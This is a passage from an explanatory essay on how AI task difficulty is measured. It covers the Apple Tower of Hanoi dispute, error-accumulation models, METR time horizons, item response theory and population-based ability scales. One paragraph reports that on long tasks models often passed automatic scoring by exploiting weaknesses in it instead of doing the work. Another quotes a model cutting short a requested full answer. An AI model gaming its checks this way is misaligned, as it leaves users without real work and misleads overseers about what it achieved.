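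But independent errors do not explain everything Apple's researchers saw. Marcus reads their chart as showing that Claude solved just under 80% of seven-disc puzzles and almost no eight-disc ones. If the first figure was about 75%, the formula predicts roughly 56% for eight discs. According to Shojaee and colleagues' figures, Claude also made its first mistake in the eight-disc puzzle at around move 40 or 50. A model that made a mistake about once in 50 moves would solve the 31-move five-disc puzzle only a little over half the time, yet Claude was nearly perfect at that size. Claude was evidently more likely to get any given move wrong when the puzzle was bigger.

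### Why errors may not be independent

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer one explanation. To write the next token, a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter and ignore the rest. They suppose that it does this slightly inaccurately, and that the inaccuracies build up as the text gets longer. A wrong token appears once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, a noise rate, *r*, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions the formula reduces to

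accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

This curve stays flat longer than the one for independent errors and then drops faster. If a model completes half of its 200-step tasks, independent errors would mean it completes 71% of 100-step tasks and 25% of 400-step tasks. The two-direction formula gives 94% and 16%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, and they report that the simple formula for independent errors did not. The general formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it follow one fixed method, the formula fitted. The good fit shows that a collapse need not mean that the model has stopped following the rule,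 though it doesn't prove that noise of this kind is the cause.

Errors can also bunch together. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of moves right on average, but makes all its errors in one run in ten, where it gets 1% of moves wrong. It would complete about 91% of its eight-disc puzzles, compared with 77% if the same number of errors fell at random. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that errors also gather at particular points in a text. By the estimate they use, only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and most of the others are nearly certain once the model has enough text to go on. If so, a model's chance of getting a long text right depends more on the number of hard decisions in it than on its length.

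A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows how one mistake can spoil the rest of a run. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At move 23 it tried to move disc 5, although in the shortest solution every odd-numbered move belongs to the smallest disc. It listed invalid moves for 40 more steps, then said at move 63 that the puzzle was solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. Someone with real discs would have noticed the problem at once by looking at the pegs, but the model had only its own text to show where the discs were.

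### Was the test fair?

Critics of the Apple paper argued that some of the failures came from how the researchers set up and scored the test. The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. Some of its objections are sound, although it began as a joke and contained errors, and Marcus dismisses it for those reasons in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The Apple group changed its paper in response to criticism.

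The first objection was that long solutions exceed the output a model is allowed. Lawsen counts about ten tokens per move, so fifteen discs would need some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. An early version of his comment assumed that models had to rewrite the growing list of moves after each one, so only six or seven discs would have fit, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. On the corrected figures, twelve discs fit, and eight need only about 2,550 tokens. Output limits therefore explain the failures on very tall towers but not those at eight discs. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed towers of more than twelve discs.

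A model may also stop early because it has learned to avoid very long answers. Lawsen cites an informal replication in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The simulator marks such an answer wrong, just as it would an illegal move. This could explain the otherwise puzzling finding that models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, and perhaps part of the sudden drop between seven and eight discs. But it can't explain the many illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found early in lists. The prompt also asked for the complete list, and a user who needs one is no better off with a model that could have produced it but didn't than with one that couldn't.

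The most embarrassing error was in River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution, so the researchers had been marking models wrong for not solving it. Six pairs and a boat have at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, and a short program could have tried them all. Researchers can be certain of the right answer to a software-easy test only if somebody runs the software. Shojaee and colleagues now leave out the cases with six or more pairs. They say their conclusion stands because models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

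Shojaee and colleagues suggest that a model can manage 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail at 11 in River Crossing because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seen few of them in training. A simpler explanation is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the rule determines every move in advance, so the solver doesn't have to search. Most solvers know no such rule for River Crossing. With three pairs and a boat for two, there are 21 possible first boatloads, many of which break the safety condition, and the solver sometimes has to bring people back to make progress. The Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a solver can carry out a known procedure for a long time, while River Crossing also tests whether it can find one. Averaging results from the two puzzles, or plotting both against the number of moves, mixes up these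 abilities.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Supplying the algorithm did not help the models, which is what one would expect if they had already learned the algorithm and had trouble only with carrying it out. The result is therefore weaker evidence against them than it first seems. The method for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and online tutorials. Telling people how to do long multiplication likewise does not help them much if they already know how and keep losing their place.

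Shojaee and colleagues answered this by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the algorithm they supplied is a weak test, because it involves trying every possible move and backing up from dead ends instead of specifying which checker to move next. Following it on paper can therefore take many more steps than the solution itself.

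Raju and Netrapalli ran a cleaner version with the Tower of Hanoi. Their prompt gave a rule for choosing the disc at each move: write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 24 is 11000 in binary, with the first 1 in fourth place, so disc 4 moves. They also labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, following their curve for accumulating noise. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long tasks, draws on similar findings and attributes many such failures to mistakes in execution rather than an inability to plan.

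Models can also demonstrate the method by writing a program for it. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function that prints the solution for fifteen discs. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give precise figures. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly got a working program from Qwen3-30B, a model small enough to run on his laptop, though the animation it then drew had the towers upside down.

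Marcus discounts the programs because a model can reproduce code from the web without understanding the puzzle, and such a model will be of little help with a new one. He is right that a correct Hanoi program is weak evidence of understanding, but for the same reason, a mistake at move 50 is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand. A programmer who writes the five lines correctly and then loses track while writing out 1,023 moves by hand clearly understands the puzzle.

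### Newer models

The models in the Apple study are now old, and later results are mixed. Utsho and colleagues tested six newer models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and checked every answer with a program. The six included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. As in the Apple study, the models did well on small puzzles and much worse beyond some threshold, often losing more than 50% of their accuracy. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and doing better at one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. But the study did not test the stronger systems released since. The best of those make no mistakes when they multiply two 20-digit numbers, which takes 400 single-digit products by the school method. Multiplication is a different task, but this result suggests that the leading models can now carry out simple steps for much longer than those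 of early 2025.

Better results are also possible without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The paper notes that a model that errs once in 1,000 steps would be certain to fail at this length if it worked straight through. *LEAD* likewise finds that splitting a long task into parts is necessary for stable results.

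Asking the model for each move several times and taking the majority answer can also reduce errors. If a model gives the wrong move once in 1,000 tries and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be wrong only about once in 100 million moves. At that rate, it would complete a million moves without an error about 99 times in 100. Voting won't help if the model tends to make the same mistake every time.

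### The model alone or the model with tools

Most of the facts in this dispute are settled. The models of 2025 could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they could not reliably list the moves for eight discs themselves. People who accept both facts still disagree about what those facts mean because they are judging different things.

Shojaee and colleagues judge the model on its own. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could give the answer, because the teacher wants to see whether they understand. They also argue that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps by itself can hardly be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools. The exam comparison is only partly apt, since a teacher testing understanding would not set a problem with 1,023 nearly identical steps. The second argument is an empirical claim,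 and the Hanoi programs count against it in the simplest case, because models wrote correct code for a procedure they could not carry out themselves.

In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, judges the whole system. He finds it scientifically interesting whether a language model can play the Tower of Hanoi, but thinks it matters more whether systems built with language models can, and they clearly can. His example is counting the letter *r* in a string. A model that writes one line of code for this has made a tool that is always right, while a better model that counts the letters itself costs about a million times as much per answer. Willison likewise cares whether models are useful now, especially with tools, and not whether they will lead to AGI. Marcus replied that their usefulness doesn't stop him from challenging claims that AGI is imminent.

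Marcus sees the success with code as vindicating his view, because code consists of explicit rules and he has long argued that AI needs to combine such rules with neural networks. But this makes it harder to use the Apple results as he does. If AGI should combine human flexibility with the reliability of software, then the system to test is a model that can run software. When a model fails without software, that supports his narrower conclusion that language models can't replace conventional algorithms. It doesn't show that a system built around a language model can't reach AGI, unless we also assume that the model must do everything itself.

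His demand for reliability still applies to the combined system. Giving a model a Python interpreter removes classes of error, as Arbuzov and colleagues note, but it also makes new errors possible, such as the skipped scripts and miscopied results in the addition test described earlier. A first-year student's program would not make those mistakes, and testing the model without tools would not reveal them.

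Testing without tools is the better way to find out how long a model can follow instructions before it makes a mistake. That matters for work no program can do, such as following a long argument in words. It doesn't help much in deciding whether to use the model to solve a Tower of Hanoi, since nobody needs to do that by hand. Testing with tools is closer to how people actually use these systems, but on a famous puzzle it may measure only whether the model remembers the standard code. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become informative when no ready-made program exists. Changing the rules is an easy way to make the standard program less useful. If discs may move only between neighbouring pegs, for example, the usual program makes illegal moves, and the shortest solution for eight discs grows from 255 moves to 6,560. A student who understands the original five-line program can work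 out the new one, and a computer can check the result just as easily.

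## The case for replacing "easy" with a measured scale

Chollet and Marcus disagree about which easy tasks AI should pass, but both divide tasks into easy ones and the rest. Other researchers would rather rate each task's difficulty with a number. Difficulty usually comes in degrees. Each extra disc makes the Tower of Hanoi harder, for example, and any line between its easy and hard sizes is arbitrary. Percentage scores don't help much, because 90% on one benchmark may be a smaller achievement than 40% on another. If tasks and models were rated on a common scale, people who draw the line for "easy" at different points could still agree about what a model can do.

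A scale needs a unit, and researchers have looked for one in three places.

| Scale | A task is harder if | Whose difficulty it records |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | skilled people take longer to do it | the people whom the researchers timed |
| Results of many models | fewer models get it right | the models in the data |
| Rated demands | it requires more of some ability or knowledge | whoever wrote and applied the ratings, or a population used to adjust them |

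### Timing people at work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a professional about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take a day or more of work.

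To get these times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The first study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. When METR has no successful attempt for a task, it generally uses an estimate.

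Each model then tries each task several times, and METR counts every try as a success or a failure. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as the tasks get longer:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and P is 1/2. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a family of similar tasks, so that twenty versions of one problem do not dominate the result.

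Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate *p*:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/4. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.8. Its 80% horizon is then 240 minutes × (1/4)^1.25, or about 42 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Expected success of the invented model |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 42 minutes | 80% |
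| 1 hour | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |

A "four-hour model" is therefore far from reliable on one-hour tasks. By the same formula, it reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 46 seconds or less, so only those would count as model-easy. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they would require many more tasks, most very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The method is therefore least precise for the tasks people would normally call easy.

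The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain these differences.

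### How long the horizons have become

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of about 129 days according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data.

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (2025) | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
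| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |

The last figure, 12 hours, is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. METR (2026) reported that after it enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of those.

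In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with the words "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

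Long tasks also give models more chances to cheat. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed. In such runs, a model typically exploits a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work.

### Does human time predict what models can do?

The scale is useful only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. They do across the whole original set, where Kwa and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate. This means a straight-line relation between the two accounts for 83% of the variation in success rate, which is a close fit.

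The fit is much weaker inside single task sets. One commenter calculated R² values of 0.27, 0.48 and 0.01 for them. This is partly to be expected, because the combined set runs from tasks that take a second to tasks that take more than a day, and models do better on the short ones. Within a narrower range, other differences between tasks matter more. The seven tasks in one of METR's three sets are all rated at eight hours, so human time cannot explain any differences among them. The weak fit is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scale on a particular task, because knowing that a job takes a person 20 minutes rather than 10 is little help in predicting whether a model can do it.

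Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It does over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many tasks that people would call quick but not trivial take between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time is almost useless for predicting difficulty for AI.

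A calculator is an extreme case of a solver whose success depends on the type of task and hardly at all on how long a person would take. It multiplies two 3-digit numbers and two 13-digit numbers equally well, and it fails at every task that isn't arithmetic. If someone fitted METR's curve to a mixture of such tasks, β would be close to zero and *h* would mean nothing. Two of METR's rules keep some of these cases out. Its human workers can use a computer, so a long multiplication takes them seconds. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. These rules are sensible for choosing tasks, but they can't show that human time is a good measure of difficulty for every kind of solver. That has to be checked for each one, and it holds only roughly for language models.

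### Messy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and usually a result that a program can check, but much real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks even when the tasks took humans the same time. METR found that success on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, so the trend may hold even if the horizon for messy work is shorter. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work.

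The November update tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Failures like these are hard to place on a scale of hours, because the time a person spends on a task is a poor measure of how much judgement it takes.

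Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, his METR-based estimate for the leading models in September is 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes.

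Part of this gap comes from how Naam makes the comparison. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, not a METR measurement. The choice of 80% also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon is therefore probably a few hours, even if their 80% horizon is a few minutes. If the two figures were 2.5 hours and 12 minutes, β would be only about 0.55. With a curve that shallow, agents still fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones. Some of the short tasks may depend on knowledge that only the staff have, and some may be impossible for anyone. Naam is right that one cannot infer a company's productivity from METR's chart, but his own evidence suggests that working time is a poor guide to which real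 tasks agents can complete, whichever horizon one picks.

### How firm are METR's numbers?

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its results depend on its own choices. In one test, the note's author replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new scores describe a better model, so the real model's mistakes on easy tasks had been making it look better at hard ones. This happened because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. A few failures on very short tasks make it slope gently, and a gentle slope takes longer to come down to 50%. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

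Other changes also mattered:

- Reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can matter.
- Human times are noisy. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four.

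METR concludes that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and that most reasonable analyses give results within its wide confidence intervals. The trend is less sensitive to the choice of analysis than the individual time horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The horizons rose by 28–47% when he accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times.

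Those failed attempts raise the question of whose time the scale should use. METR's workers are skilled, but they are new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues took some jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A job that takes an insider ten minutes could therefore be a one-hour or a three-hour task on METR's scale. People without the training would never finish many of these tasks, so there is no meaningful time to record for them. A task that is short on METR's scale is quick for a capable newcomer, but it may not be human-easy for the public.

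### Difficulty from the results of many models

Instead of timing people, researchers can let the models' own answers determine how hard a question is. The simplest way is to count how many models get it wrong. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for educational tests, goes further and estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

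P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the ability of the model taking the test.
- *b* is the difficulty of the question.
- *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.
- *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…

If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% on a question with *a* = 1 and 95% on one with *a* = 3. If its ability is one unit lower, the chances are 27% and 5%.

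A computer estimates θ and *b* by finding the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. A question that only strong models answer correctly gets a high *b*, and a model that answers such questions correctly gets a high θ. This makes it possible to compare models that took partly different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

METR's curve has the same form as the item response theory formula, with the logarithm of human time replacing *b*, the logarithm of the horizon replacing θ, and β replacing *a*. But METR sets the difficulty of each task by timing people, while item response theory infers it from the answers. METR's slope also varies by model rather than by question.

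Inferring difficulty this way avoids assuming that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but the resulting units have no everyday meaning. Readers understand an hour of work, but they can't interpret a difficulty of 1.5 unless they know which models took the test. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 10 to every θ and every *b* would leave all the predictions unchanged.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied this method to published results on six sets of questions, including school science, mathematics, reasoning puzzles and professional knowledge. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each set. They used the Rasch model, the simplest version of the theory, in which every question has the same discrimination. When every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order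 as a plain count of wrong answers.

Newer models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used to make the ranking, also did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. The ranking agreed only weakly with human labels such as school grade.

Even so, the ranking is based only on downloadable models that were on a public leaderboard in 2023 and 2024. A question that most of those models missed may be trivial for the leading systems of late 2026. Kordi and colleagues accept that the difficulty of each question could change as models' abilities change. A scale based on human performance also shifts, but much more slowly.

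Giving each model a single θ also implies that if one model is more likely than another to answer one question correctly, it is more likely to answer each of the others correctly, at least when every question has a positive *a*. But one language model may be better at arithmetic and another at law, and a single ability score averages over that difference.

### Training on easy or hard questions

The choice of difficulty scale can change whether a model appears to learn to solve hard problems by training on easy ones. Developers would like this to work because good answers to hard problems are expensive to collect, and for some problems nobody knows the answer.

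*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) reports that models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Its measures of hardness included school grade, expert ratings, the thinking skills a question requires, question or answer length, number of reasoning steps, and a model's own performance.

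Kordi and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They divided each of their six sets into ten equal groups by Rasch difficulty. They trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine, comparing each score with the model's score before this training. They used seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training usually helped most on questions of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. In MMLU-Pro, a set of academic and professional questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on the next-easiest groups but quickly got worse on the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. In BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, it left scores on the easy questions lower than before training. School mathematics problems were a partial exception, since training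 at one level of difficulty moderately helped Qwen models at other levels, but mostly did not help Llama models.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), by Ding and colleagues, had already found that training helps most when the training and test questions are about equally hard. For some subjects, it too applied item response theory to models' answers. But according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's group selected the models whose rankings agreed best with human judges, so the scale is a compromise between difficulty for models and difficulty for people.

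Kordi and colleagues think that human labels explain much of their disagreement with Hase and colleagues. If human difficulty and model difficulty are only weakly related, many questions that people call easy will be hard for models, so a model trained on them gets practice at both model-easy and model-hard questions. This is plausible, and it would mean that Hase's result is correct for human-easy questions but is little evidence about model-easy ones. But Hase and colleagues also compared a few broad levels of difficulty, while Kordi and colleagues compared ten narrow ones, which makes the gap between the extremes larger. Repeating the same training with both kinds of label and the same number of levels would show how much the labels matter.

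The result about hard training data is the most useful one for judging AI. Developers increasingly train models on difficult problems and report scores on difficult benchmarks. Kordi and colleagues warn that such scores do not establish that a model can answer easy questions, and they recommend testing the whole range of difficulty. Their own models were small and already well trained to follow instructions, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's leading systems.

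We may still learn something about models from human labels that we can't learn from the models' wrong answers. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) examined the internal values of 60 language models as the models read problems from Easy2Hard-Bench. They fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict each problem's difficulty from those values. For competition mathematics, the predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with human-based difficulty, and they were more accurate for larger models. Difficulty derived from models' answers was much harder to predict. Models may therefore represent something close to the human idea of a hard problem, even when that isn't what makes them fail. However, the two kinds of label cover different sets of problems, so the comparison is imperfect.

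### Rating what a task demands

Human time and model results both produce one number for each task. They do not explain why a task is hard. ADeLe, a framework that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, rates each task on 18 separate dimensions, from level 0 to level 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities:

- attention and scanning
- understanding language, and expressing ideas in it
- forming new concepts and abstractions
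- identifying relevant information, regulating one's own thinking, and knowing what one doesn't know
- modelling other people's minds
- logical reasoning, and quantitative reasoning
- spatial and physical reasoning

Five of the 18 dimensions concern knowledge of everyday life and of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. The last two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the task has appeared before in books, in tests or on the internet. Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs, so it corresponds to METR's measure of difficulty.

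Multiplying two 13-digit numbers would presumably rate higher for volume than for knowledge, while a short question about an obscure law would be the reverse. If a model can do only one of these tasks, the ratings may help explain why. Comparing a new task's demands with the levels a model has managed before can also help predict how the model will do on it.

A language model rates each task using written rubrics, without seeing any answers from the models under test. The ratings therefore don't depend on how any particular model performs, but they do depend on human ideas about difficulty, because people chose the 18 dimensions and wrote the descriptions of each level. If language models have trouble with something that no rubric mentions, such as the way long numbers split into tokens, they can fail a task that is rated low on every dimension.

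Comparing dimensions is also hard. Level 3 in logical reasoning and level 3 in social knowledge have separate descriptions, which don't guarantee that the two are equally demanding. ADeLe's original rule of thumb was that one-tenth as many people can do a task with each step up in level, but nobody had checked this against people's actual performance.

### Using the world's population as a yardstick

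Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check it and give all the dimensions a common unit. They define a task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where *p* is the share of the world's population who would succeed and *B* is the base of the scale. Each extra level divides the share by *B*. If one person in 1,000 can do a task, it is at level 3 when *B* is 10, and at about 4.3 when *B* is 5. A task that half of all people can do is at level 0.3 when *B* is 10, so on such a scale the tasks that most people in the world can do are those below 0.3.

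No one has given a test to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated the shares in four steps:

1. They collected questions with known human success rates from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the UK Biobank health study, and a benchmark called ReliabilityBench.
2. A language model rated the demands of each question with ADeLe's rubrics.
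3. Language models estimated how the whole world would do, given the question, a description of the people who had taken the test and their success rate. In one example, 19% of 15-year-olds had solved a problem about walking speed. The models had to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.
4. For each dimension, the researchers kept the questions on which no other dimension had a higher rating. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. The slope of the line gives *B*.

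If ADeLe's rule of thumb were right, *B* would come out at about 10 every time. It ranged from about 1.3 to 32.

| Dimension | Estimated *B* | Level of a one-in-1,000 task by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 2.0 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 2.4 |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 12.5 |
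| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 14.7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 29.9 |

Going from level 1 to level 3 therefore reduces the expected share of people who succeed about a thousandfold for volume, but only about 2.6-fold for comprehension. Treating the original levels as equal would be badly misleading. The bottom rows also show a problem with the ratings. ADeLe's levels stop at "5 or more", so a *B* close to 1 means the rubric barely distinguishes what most people can do from what few can. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some of the levels and finding harder questions for the top ones.

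The individual bases are rough. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for unusual tasks explains only 12% of the variation. For modelling other minds, the slope was negative, which would imply that tasks get easier as their level rises. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions at the higher levels. They also explain some of the results by the limits of language models, such as trouble with long texts, although *p* is supposed to describe people.

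The biggest doubt is about the third step, in which language models stand in for the world's population. To test them, the researchers gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. The subgroup's own success rate would have been off by about 7, so the models' adjustments improved the estimates.

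On TIMSS, the models' estimates did not improve on the unadjusted rates of single countries. Their average error was 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the unadjusted rates, and their correlation with the true results was weaker, at most 0.71 against 0.83. The models did best with the United States, England, Australia and similar countries. For another group, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates were useless for ranking the questions. Most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best. Even a perfect result on this test would only show that a model can estimate the results of a whole sample from part of it. The final step, from the sample to the world, can't be checked because there are no worldwide results.

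The choice of questions also limits the scale. Romero and colleagues excluded every question that required a picture, so the scale doesn't cover recognising a bird, which nearly everyone can do. Most of the remaining questions come from school and reasoning tests. Test designers rarely include a question that only one person in 1,000 can answer, so the upper levels are based mainly on extrapolation.

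The world's population is also an unusual standard for judging AI. It includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than if the standard were healthy, educated adults. They argue that the choice matters little as long as everyone uses the same standard, just as the metre works well regardless of what it was originally based on.

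Changing the group of people a scale is based on can change the order of the tasks, whereas basing the metre on a different object would not change which things are longer. Some changes of group do keep the order. If very young children, roughly 8% of humanity, fail every question, leaving them out lowers every level by the same 0.04 when *B* is 10. But fifteen-year-olds probably do better than the average adult at school algebra and worse at filling in a tax return, so a scale based on teenagers would rank those two tasks differently from one based on adults.

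## Whether the tasks people find hard are the ones AI finds hard

A scale based on human working time, or on the share of people who succeed, is informative about AI only if roughly the same tasks are hard for people and models. Most measurements since 2024 show a positive relation between the two kinds of difficulty, ranging from weak to strong depending on which tasks researchers compare and how much they average. The most famous view is that the two orders of difficulty are opposite, so AI does best at what people find hardest. Others hold that the orders are much the same, or that they have little to do with each other.

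### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec famously wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animal brains have had about a billion years to get better at seeing and moving, so people do both superbly without noticing the work involved. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it feels hard because human brains are still bad at it, not because it is hard in itself. In a chess-playing robot, for example, picking up the pieces is a harder engineering problem than choosing the moves.

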